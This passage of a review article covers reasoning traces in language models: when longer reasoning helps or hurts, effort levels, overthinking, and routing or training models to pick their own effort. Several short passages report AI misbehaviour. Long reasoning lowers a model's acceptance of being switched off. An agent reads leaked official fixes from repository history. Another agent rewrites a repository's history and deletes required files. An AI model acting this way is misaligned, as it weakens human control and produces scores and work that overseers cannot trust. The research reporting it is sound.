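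- reason only in a given language
- stay under a word limit
- end the reasoning with a set phrase
- write the reasoning in JSON, a structured data format
- use only capital letters
- use no commas

Six open models from 2025 followed the instruction in 15.6% of their reasoning traces on average. Compliance rose to 57.3% when the researchers asked the models to write their reasoning in the visible answer and apply the same instruction there. The best model, the largest Qwen3, reached 25.0% in its trace and 78.7% in its answer.

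Models followed some types of instruction far more often than others. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language, and every other model did so at least 27% of the time, but no model ever produced a trace in JSON or in capitals. R1's success with languages may come from a reward DeepSeek added in training for staying in one language. Kwon and colleagues suggest the failures also come from training, in which developers focus heavily on whether the final answer is right and pay little attention to how the trace looks.

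Models also complied less on harder questions. Across the five sources of questions, a model's accuracy and compliance had an average correlation of 0.78. That estimate is rough because there are only five points per model, but the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning.

Telling the models that they had broken the instruction and letting them try again raised compliance by about 17 points, though every model stayed below 45%. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on a few hundred traces rewritten to follow the instructions raised compliance from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more of this training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

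None of the six instructions asked for sub-questions, so any conclusion about self-ask is an inference. Reasoning models already ask themselves questions in their traces, so a request to pose sub-questions is probably easier to follow than a request for capitals or JSON. But if a prompt requires the model to list every sub-question before answering any, the trace may well drift back to the model's usual style, especially on a hard problem, where a user might most want the structure. The user of a commercial model usually can't see the full trace to check.

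A safer option is to ask for the sub-questions and their answers in the visible reply, where the models in this test followed instructions nearly four times as often and the user can check the result. This doesn't control what the model does before it replies, so a reasoning model may answer the Taft question in its trace and then write out the year and the president as two steps. If the order of the work matters, a program can send each sub-question as a separate request, as in decomposed prompting, so that the model has to answer the question about the year before it sees the one about the president.

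Kwon and colleagues tested no Claude models or commercial OpenAI models, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release those models' full reasoning traces. Their results date from October 2025, and newer models probably have more control over what they write while reasoning.

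## On which tasks does more reasoning help, and where does it do harm?

More reasoning helps a great deal on problems with many steps that depend on each other, such as competition mathematics and programming. In recent reasoning models, it also improves answers on some tasks that chain-of-thought prompting barely improved in 2024, including short factual questions. Each increase in effort tends to help less than the one before, and longer reasoning makes answers worse on a few kinds of task.

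### Steps helped with calculation

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of when chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helps ordinary models. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding a shortest path, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without.

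Their own tests, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, showed the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. It brought no overall gain even on MuSiQue, one of the sets of multi-step factual questions on which self-ask had done well.

The most quoted finding is that as much as 95% of the gain from written steps on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. By this measure, a question counts as mathematical if the model happened to write an equation. In a more direct test, the researchers had models turn math problems into short Python programs and then get the answer by stating it at once, working through the program step by step, or running the program on a computer. Having the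 program mostly did not help a model that then answered at once. Working through it helped a lot, and running it usually helped most. Sprague and colleagues concluded that written steps mainly help a model carry out a calculation, and that they are "a poor (but universal) approximation" to software built for the purpose.

### One model with reasoning off and on

All 14 of those models were ordinary ones. To see whether the pattern survives reasoning training, the cleanest comparison runs a single model with its reasoning switched off and on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports such a comparison on about twenty tests. Here are nine of them for the larger model, V4-Pro, as scores out of 100:

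| Task | Test | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Very hard competition mathematics | MathArena Apex | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Programming problems | LiveCodeBench | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Finding passages in a very long text | MRCR | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Mixed subjects | MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
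| Short factual questions | SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| Repairing software | SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Working with many tools | MCPAtlas | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

Competition mathematics and programming still gain a lot, and a mixed exam still gains only a few points. But the mathematics rows measure something different from what Sprague and colleagues measured, because DeepSeek told the model to "reason step by step" on math questions even with reasoning off. The 62-point gain on HMMT is therefore what trained reasoning adds to a chain-of-thought prompt. The comparison is flawed because the model was limited to 8,000 tokens with reasoning off, against 128,000 at high effort and 384,000 at max. Most ordinary written solutions would fit in 8,000 tokens, so the limit probably explains little of a gap that large.

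Scores rose even more on the long-text test than on programming. That fits the 2024 account less well, because finding a passage involves hardly any calculation. Perhaps the trace helps by letting the model list and compare candidate passages before it answers.

The results on short factual questions are also surprising. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes hurt, on questions that depend on knowledge. V4-Pro gained 1.2 points at high effort, which is consistent with that finding, but another 11.7 at max. The smaller V4-Flash rose from 23.1 to 28.9 at high effort and 34.1 at max. A trace can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but a long one may turn up related facts that lead to the answer or rule out a wrong guess. These figures come only from DeepSeek's models,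 and DeepSeek does not explain them.

Reasoning helped less with software repair than with the programming problems, although both involve code. An agent that repairs software runs commands and reads the results with or without a reasoning trace, and those results partly substitute for written reasoning steps.

### What each increase buys

DeepSeek's later model, V4.1-Flash, gained 9.2 points between effort 25 and effort 100, or roughly 7 points for each doubling of the tokens. At that rate, the gain per extra token shrinks as the traces get longer. If a model gained 7 points with every doubling and began with traces of 10,000 tokens, it would need 10,000 extra tokens for the first 7 points, another 20,000 for the next 7 and another 40,000 for the 7 after that.

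The gains from more reasoning level off, and more than half of the tokens in a maximum-effort run add only the last small part of the gain. The same holds for agents. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the score on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, from 66.0% to 74.2%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, from 82.4% to 90.6%. The last step up to 100 contributed very little of that gain but made the agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

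The gains flatten because more reasoning only helps on questions that the model gets wrong but could solve with more effort, and fewer of these remain as effort rises. How many remain depends on the test. Going from high to max effort gave V4-Pro 1.2 points on HMMT and 10.9 on Apex. But it removed a similar share of the remaining errors on both, about 20% on HMMT and 15% on Apex. Maximum effort may therefore be worth using when each mistake matters a lot, even on a test where the curve looks flat.

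Effort can also matter more than these averages suggest. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests agents on simulated scientific discovery, ran V4.1-Flash on its 84 hardest cases. The model solved 32 at its default effort and 57 at maximum. The maximum runs also had a far higher limit on tokens per call (393,216 against 16,384), so the effort setting doesn't account for the whole difference. A stronger model, listed as Sol, led Flash by 46 points when Flash ran at its default and by 17 when it ran at maximum, so most of the gap at default came from how much reasoning Flash could do.

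### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Psychologists have known for decades that people do worse at some tasks when they reason in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, picked six such tasks and predicted that reasoning would hurt language models only on the three where people and models seem to share the same limitation.

The first was learning an artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and had to say whether a new string followed them. Half of the new strings did. The others differed from a valid string by one letter. These are some of the results on 4,400 problems, where guessing scores 50%:

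| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

In the second task, the model saw a computer-generated image of a face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem matched on seven features, including age group, eye color and hair length, so a verbal description could hardly distinguish them. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse when they reasoned step by step. In the third task, the model had to learn labels that followed a simple rule with exceptions, and step-by-step reasoning raised the number of rounds it needed by up to 331%. The proposed explanation, which also applies to people, is that reasoning in words favors rules that are short and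 easy to state, while these tasks depend on something else.

The study's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is its weakest evidence because it compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is sounder, and it shows a large drop only for GPT-4o. Six other models lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse.

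The prediction was less accurate on the other three tasks, where the researchers expected no harm. Liu and colleagues reported none in the first version of the paper, but in the 2025 conference version they describe the effects as a mix of gains, losses and no change. Still, a person's trouble with a task seems to be a useful warning sign.

### Long traces are wrong more often

Many studies report that a model's wrong answers come with longer traces than its right ones. This alone is almost no evidence that length does harm, because models write longer traces on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often.

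Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 50 easy questions and gets 96% right, then uses 10,000 tokens on each of 50 hard questions and gets 40% right. Its long traces are wrong far more often than its short ones, but the extra reasoning may still have helped. If the model would have solved only 10% of the hard questions with 1,000 tokens each, the extra reasoning quadrupled its score on them.

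The same correlation can also support the opposite advice, that models should stay with each idea for longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers to hard questions used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. Wang and colleagues called this underthinking, because the models dropped promising ideas too early.

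Length can also do harm directly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says that accuracy often rises with length and then falls. Wu and colleagues (2026), whose work *The Deterministic Horizon* also summarizes, explain this by errors that build up from step to step. A simplified formula, with invented numbers, gives the idea:

chance of error ≈ a × n + d ÷ n

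Here n is the number of steps, a is the risk of a slip in any one step, and d is how hard the problem is for this model. If there are too few steps, each has to do too much, and if there are too many, the slips add up. If a is 0.001 and d is 2.5, the best choice is 50 steps, which gives a 10% chance of error. The chance is 12.5% at 25 steps and about 21% at 200. For a more capable model, with d at 0.4, the best choice falls to 20 steps, which matches Wu and colleagues' finding that the best length shrinks as models improve. The formula leaves out checking, which can remove errors as well as add them. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to the limited capacity of the model's attention.

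### Distracting details

To test whether longer reasoning itself does harm, researchers have to vary its length on the same questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) did this in two ways. In the controlled version, the researchers requested different amounts of reasoning with token budgets and phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or with OpenAI's effort levels. In the natural version, they mentioned no budget, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

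One set of trivial questions always had the answer 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. In both versions of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% without reasoning and about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. In the natural version with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% on its shortest responses and 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was much less affected. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3 improved with longer reasoning in the controlled version.

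The traces suggest why this happens. The models tried to use every detail in the prompt, and they often reached the simple answer but then went back to the distractions. Familiar wording could also mislead them. One question stated the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is 1, but the models tended to recognize the birthday paradox and start solving that instead. Adding distractions improved o3's score on these questions, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognize.

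A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. In the data, hours of study were the best predictor. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this.

Gema and colleagues also used logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. In the natural version, all the models' longer responses were less accurate. In the controlled version, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error.

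That difference supports an objection a LessWrong commenter made to *Inverse scaling in test time compute*. A model that gets confused on one attempt will probably write more and also get the answer wrong, even if it does well on its other attempts at the same question. Comparing five responses to one question controls for difficulty but not for this confusion. The objection is strong against the natural results, including R1's fall from 70% to 30%, a fall that did not show up in the controlled version. It is much weaker against Opus 4's drop in counting, because the researchers chose how much reasoning to request.

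The tasks are also unusual because Gema and colleagues were looking for questions on which reasoning hurts. They found no such effect on standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to math problems. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the distractions better.

Longer reasoning changed the answers to some questions that have no right answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether it would accept being switched off, the share of responses accepting it fell from 60% without reasoning to 47% with long reasoning. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

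Tests of common sense and social understanding give similar but weaker evidence than the counting task. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did best on questions about what other people know or believe when they reasoned a moderate amount. Long reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting the thinking tokens helped, so length was probably part of the cause.

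### Reasoning past the right answer

After reaching the right answer, a model may keep checking it, which takes extra time and money, or it may replace it with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call the first verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking, and they measured how often each occurs.

They split each trace at its line breaks. After each piece, they cut the trace off, added a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer, and made it give one. The first cut that produces a right answer marks the point where the model could have stopped. If the finished trace also ends in the right answer, everything after that point was waste. If it ends in a wrong one, the extra reasoning did harm. Most of the tests used questions about images, but the researchers also ran two text models, with these results:

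| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at the first right answer | Had the right answer and lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Full traces still beat no reasoning by a wide margin in every row, so the harm cancels only part of the gain from reasoning. Much of the reasoning is also wasted. Qwen3's traces on the AIME averaged 372 steps, but the first right answer was available after about 30.

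The column for the ideal stopping point is the score for the full trace plus the share of answers lost. It doesn't show how much better stopping would gain in practice, because finding that point requires knowing the right answer. Luck can also inflate it. On a test with four options, like GPQA, a model making five independent random guesses would pick the right answer at least once about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), so some of the "lost" answers were probably just guesses.

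Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options, where lucky guesses are rarer. It appeared in 24% of the solved samples there, against 11% for multiple choice. The AIME results support this, since the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But a trace may mention the right number as one of several candidates before the model has any reason to prefer it, and an answer forced then would count as a solution. The exam also has only 30 problems.

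A stopping rule that works without the answer key did not produce the gain. The rule stopped the image models once their answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Stopping after two unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of questions on which a model had the right answer and lost it rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Early stopping removes unnecessary steps, but it also cuts off traces that would have recovered from a mistake.

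Another model classified the errors in 4,842 traces that lost a right answer. Misread images and faulty logic caused most of the losses, and arithmetic was never the main cause for any model on any test. In one example, a model correctly worked out that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase. The pattern of errors fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help most with calculation, where a later step can check an earlier one exactly.

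### Agents that think instead of acting

Reasoning can also make agents perform worse when they reason about something they could have looked up or computed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent did worse with thinking on than with it off. In some, the agent worked out a calculation in its trace, got it wrong and never ran the code tool, which it used correctly without thinking. In others, it guessed an answer and then searched for confirmation, whereas without thinking it searched for the answer. Some agents assumed a document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it.

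These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen. For DeepSeek's models, more effort improved the agent scores on most tests. The clearest exception in the V4-Pro results is MCPAtlas, where the score fell from 74.2 at high effort to 73.6 at max. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the main downside of maximum effort on that test is probably a higher bill.

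## Can a model judge how much thought a question needs?

A model can judge how much thought a question needs somewhat better than chance, but not well enough to choose its own effort level reliably. When researchers asked current models to pick a level from a task's description, their picks had no consistent advantage over random ones. Starting at low effort and retrying only the failures at high effort often saves money, but it requires a way to detect the failures. Training can teach a model to match its amount of reasoning to the question, though the published demonstrations mostly use small models and math problems.

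### What a good choice is worth

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It solves 70 of them at either low or high effort, 10 only at high effort, and 20 at neither. A low-effort attempt uses 1 unit of compute and a high-effort attempt uses 5.

| Way of choosing | Cost per question | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 1.0 | 70 |
| Always high | 5.0 | 80 |
| Random, half at each level | 3.0 | 75 |
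| Perfect chooser | 1.4 | 80 |
| Escalation after failure | 2.5 | 80 |

The perfect chooser uses high effort only on the 10 questions that need it, for a total of 90 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 140 units. It uses low effort on the 20 hopeless questions, since more reasoning wouldn't help. Escalation after failure tries low effort first and repeats a question at high effort only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. It uses 100 units on the first attempts and 150 on repeating the 30 failures. Most of the units it uses beyond the perfect chooser's 140 go to repeating the 20 hopeless questions.

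An imperfect chooser can still be useful. If it picks high effort for 8 of the 10 questions that need it and for 20 of the other 90, it uses 2.12 units per question and solves 78 of the 100.

The grouping in this example is realistic. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that reasoning length matters mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length, and stayed low on the hardest. Choosing the length well therefore helps mainly on a minority of questions, which the chooser has to find among many that look similar.

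### Eight models at every effort level

Sun and colleagues measured how much models gain from higher reasoning effort. They ran eight models from 2026 at nearly all of their effort levels: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks were the 30 problems of AIME 2026, the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

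Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on AIME rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. But on Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at its highest effort level on at least one task that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks at xhigh but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Luck could explain many of these losses, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level. If a model passes a task 70% of the time at any effort, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that it passes at low effort and fails at high effort. To check this, they analyzed runs from another benchmark, DeepSWE, with 113 software tasks and four attempts per task at each level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at one level and failed all four attempts at the next.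 Every model lost at least one task at every step up, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. However, the losses occurred at about the rate expected from chance. High effort therefore doesn't guarantee a solution that low effort would have found, but these results are not good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the losses.

The evidence on cost is stronger. The researchers took the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, like the 70 easy questions in the example, and compared their cost across levels. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the increase was smaller for most agents. Between low and xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 ran with adaptive thinking at all these levels and was free to reason less on easy tasks.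 On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task.

Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off because the extra calls cost more than skipping the reasoning saved.

Some of the benefit of high effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from models finding the answer instead of working it out. The repositories they worked in still contained the official fix in their version history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Sol's score had risen from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh, but it was 59.1% at both levels after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gained 16 and 18 points from maximum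 effort in the corrected version, so the leak doesn't explain the whole benefit. There were only 44 tasks, so each one changes a score by more than two points.

High effort also led agents to check their own work more, but the checks didn't always catch important mistakes. On a task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort than at its lower level, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted something the grader required. Its lower-effort run passed.

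### Asking the model to pick a level

In self-routing, the model picks its own effort level from the task description alone. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt that described the working conditions, listed the available levels from least to most thinking, and warned that "Thinking longer on an easy task buys nothing." They instructed the model to choose the lowest level it believed would succeed and to reply with only that level, without attempting the task or explaining its choice.

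The researchers compared these choices with random allocation and with escalation, and found no consistent advantage in cost or accuracy over either. In one of the better results, on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks when it made its own choices, while random allocation solved the same share and cost about 3% more. The 12,026 selection calls cost $44 in total, too little to explain the lack of a consistent advantage.

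The test may understate what models can do, because the selection call ran at the lowest reasoning level and the prompt didn't allow any visible working. A model might choose better after thinking about the task. But the best way to judge how hard a math problem is may be to start solving it, which uses some of the effort that the choice was supposed to save. For an agent, the task description may also leave out what makes the task hard. A one-line bug report can describe a typo or a fault that involves ten files.

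### Overconfidence

To pick the right effort, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate this chance for 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. They set the number of reasoning tokens to zero for reasoning models, because otherwise a model could have solved the task in its hidden trace before giving its estimate.

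All the models overestimated their success rate, but most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's models improved from one generation to the next.

A developer can correct a constant overestimate by subtracting it. Estimates that poorly separate the tasks a model can solve from those it can't are a worse problem, because no adjustment to the numbers will show which tasks need more effort. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model received nine programming contracts in turn and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that it could solve half of them, which meant that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many at first, but by the fifth contract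 it accepted about half, and its profits rose. It was no better at telling good contracts from bad ones, but by being stricter it made better use of the modest ability it already had. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit.

Newer models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Sun and colleagues also used, from the task descriptions alone. The average prediction was too high by 15 points for GLM-5.2, 24 points for Tmax-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The errors were 2 to 3 points smaller on an easier set of tasks, because the models lowered their predictions on the harder set by less than their success rate fell. A model with this bias will tend to think that low effort is enough when it isn't.

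Predicting how many tokens a task will take is also hard. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents estimated their token use before starting work. The estimates captured rough trends but correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

### Trying low effort first

Raising the reasoning level only after a failure avoids having to predict how much thought a question needs. Sun and colleagues simulated this using their recorded runs. They started with the run at the model's lowest reasoning level and, if it had failed, added the run at the highest level and counted the cost of both.

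They report that escalation matched or beat constant top effort on every model and benchmark. This was guaranteed, because the simulated policy solves every task that either run solved. The savings are more informative. Half the models saved at least 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. Results varied much more on Terminal-Bench. The table shows how escalation changed the cost there compared with always using top effort. The last column also includes the cost of the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour.

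| Model | Change in the bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The waiting-time column assumes that the user does nothing else while the model works, which is unlikely for a long agent task.

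Escalation saves money only when low-effort runs are cheap and often succeed. If every low-effort run fails, escalation adds the full cost of those runs to the usual top-effort cost. DeepSeek's 88% increase therefore means that its low-effort runs cost at least 88% as much as its top-effort runs. In the example with 100 questions, low effort cost a fifth as much as top effort and solved 70%.

Escalation also solved more tasks than constant top effort on Terminal-Bench, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from 83.0% to 88.6% and Kimi K3 from 73.0% to 84.3%. Part of this gain comes from having a second attempt. A model that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it 96% of the time if it can try twice. Sun and colleagues therefore used the DeepSWE runs to compare escalation with two attempts at the same level. Each entry gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

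| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

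"Low" means high for GLM-5.2, which has no lower reasoning level, and "top" means xhigh, or max for GLM-5.2. Escalation cost 10% to 38% less than two attempts at top effort but scored 3 to 14 points lower. It was more accurate than constant top effort only when top effort got a single attempt.

The method depends on checking whether a run has failed. In the simulation, the benchmark's grader did this. Software projects often have tests that can do the same, although they may miss some errors. On AIME and GPQA, the check requires the answer key, and a user who has that doesn't need the model, so the savings on those two benchmarks are mostly theoretical.

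An imperfect check also misses some of the benefit. In the 100-question example, suppose the check wrongly accepts 6 of the 30 failures. On average, high effort would have solved two of those six, so the policy solves 78 questions and uses an average of 2.2 units per question, which is about as good as the imperfect chooser described earlier. Asking the model to check itself is a poor substitute for a real test, since Barkan and colleagues cite two studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

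### Three dots

Developers can also try to make the model decide at the start of its reply whether to reason. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, found a simple prompt that makes some models do this. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models normally begin their reply after a marker that opens the reasoning. The researchers added three dots and a line break after that marker. With no further training, the model then sometimes closed the reasoning at once and answered, and sometimes reasoned at full length.

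The ellipsis prompt saves tokens, but it doesn't make the model good at choosing when to reason. The researchers sorted MATH500 problems into eight difficulty levels, and the model skipped its reasoning about equally often at every level. Other prompt wordings had the same problem.

A comparison with random choice leads to the same conclusion. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The last column, calculated here from the others, shows the accuracy of a model that reasons on a random share of the questions. The share is set so that the model uses as many tokens as it does with the ellipsis prompt.

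| Model | Always reasons | Never reasons | Ellipsis prompt | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 48.6% (10,633) | 37.5% (2,528) | 44.2% (7,453) | 44.2% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 56.7% (5,817) | 44.6% (2,403) | 55.4% (5,511) | 55.6% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 64.4% (7,815) | 43.4% (1,496) | 63.6% (7,564) | 63.6% |

The ellipsis prompt did almost exactly as well as chance for all three models. It also had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, which reasoned nearly every time.

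### Training a model to choose

Tu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to reason. A correct answer scored 2 points without reasoning and 1 point with it. A wrong answer lost 1 point without reasoning and scored 0 with it. If the model is right with probability p when it skips reasoning and q when it reasons, skipping scores 3p − 1 on average and reasoning scores q. A model that is right 95% of the time when it reasons therefore scores higher by skipping whenever its chance of being right without reasoning is above 65%. These rewards strongly favour skipping. A later stage of training added a penalty for long correct answers.

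After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning less often as problems got harder. It averaged 51.7% with 5,108 tokens, compared with 48.6% and 10,633 tokens before training, when it always reasoned. Some of the improvement probably came from better reasoning rather than better choices about when to reason, since the training also rewarded right answers.

Such training often fails because the model settles on one mode, which researchers call collapse. The choice is a single token, and reinforcement learning makes a token more frequent if it earns even slightly more reward. The model then tries the other mode less and less, so it has fewer chances to learn when that mode would have been better.

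Kassenaar's team, in a 2026 paper with the same title as Tu's, used three modes. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, had the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model begin each response with one of three words. "NoThink" calls for an answer as quickly as possible, "Short" for brief reasoning and "Long" for extended reasoning. The reward for a correct answer depends on the mode and on how many tokens follow the first word:

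NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984^L

Short: 1.2 × 0.99994^L

Long: 1.0

Here L is the number of tokens. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a response without one of the three words loses half a point.

| Tokens | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

NoThink pays best for answers under about 800 tokens, Short for those between 800 and 3,000, and Long beyond that.

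An earlier attempt with only a short and a long mode collapsed within 30 to 50 training steps, whatever the settings. It used the number puzzle Countdown, where correct solutions were about 300 tokens long and more tokens didn't help on puzzles the model failed, so there was nothing to gain from choosing between modes. The labels also became meaningless, because responses labeled short ran to about 1,000 tokens, as long as those labeled long.

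The new version used several measures to prevent this. The researchers trained on competition math, where difficulty varies widely. They counted NoThink answers over 1,024 tokens and Short answers over 3,000 as wrong, so the model couldn't choose a short mode and then reason at length. For the first 45 steps, they forced some of the attempts at each problem into each mode, because the untrained model never wrote the three words by itself. They also adjusted the training scores to balance the modes. If the model chose NoThink in 60% of its unforced attempts, its wrong NoThink answers lost 0.27 points, which is the difference between 60% and an equal one-third share. If it chose Long in 10%, its correct Long answers gained 0.23.

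Finally, they dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every attempt at an easy problem is right, the rewards differ only slightly, based on length, and the division would turn those small differences into large training signals.

At the end of training, the model still used all three modes, choosing NoThink 20% of the time, Short 32% and Long 47%. It used NoThink mostly on the easiest math problems and Long on the hardest, although it never saw the difficulty labels during training. To measure the benefit of choosing between modes, the researchers also trained models that could use only one. The AIME column averages the 2024 and 2025 exams.

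| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6% (4,743) | 83.1% (1,930) | 24.8% (12,266) |
| NoThink only | 66.8% (1,096) | 75.7% (336) | 12.1% (3,768) |
| Short only | 72.7% (2,030) | 75.6% (440) | 19.2% (7,259) |
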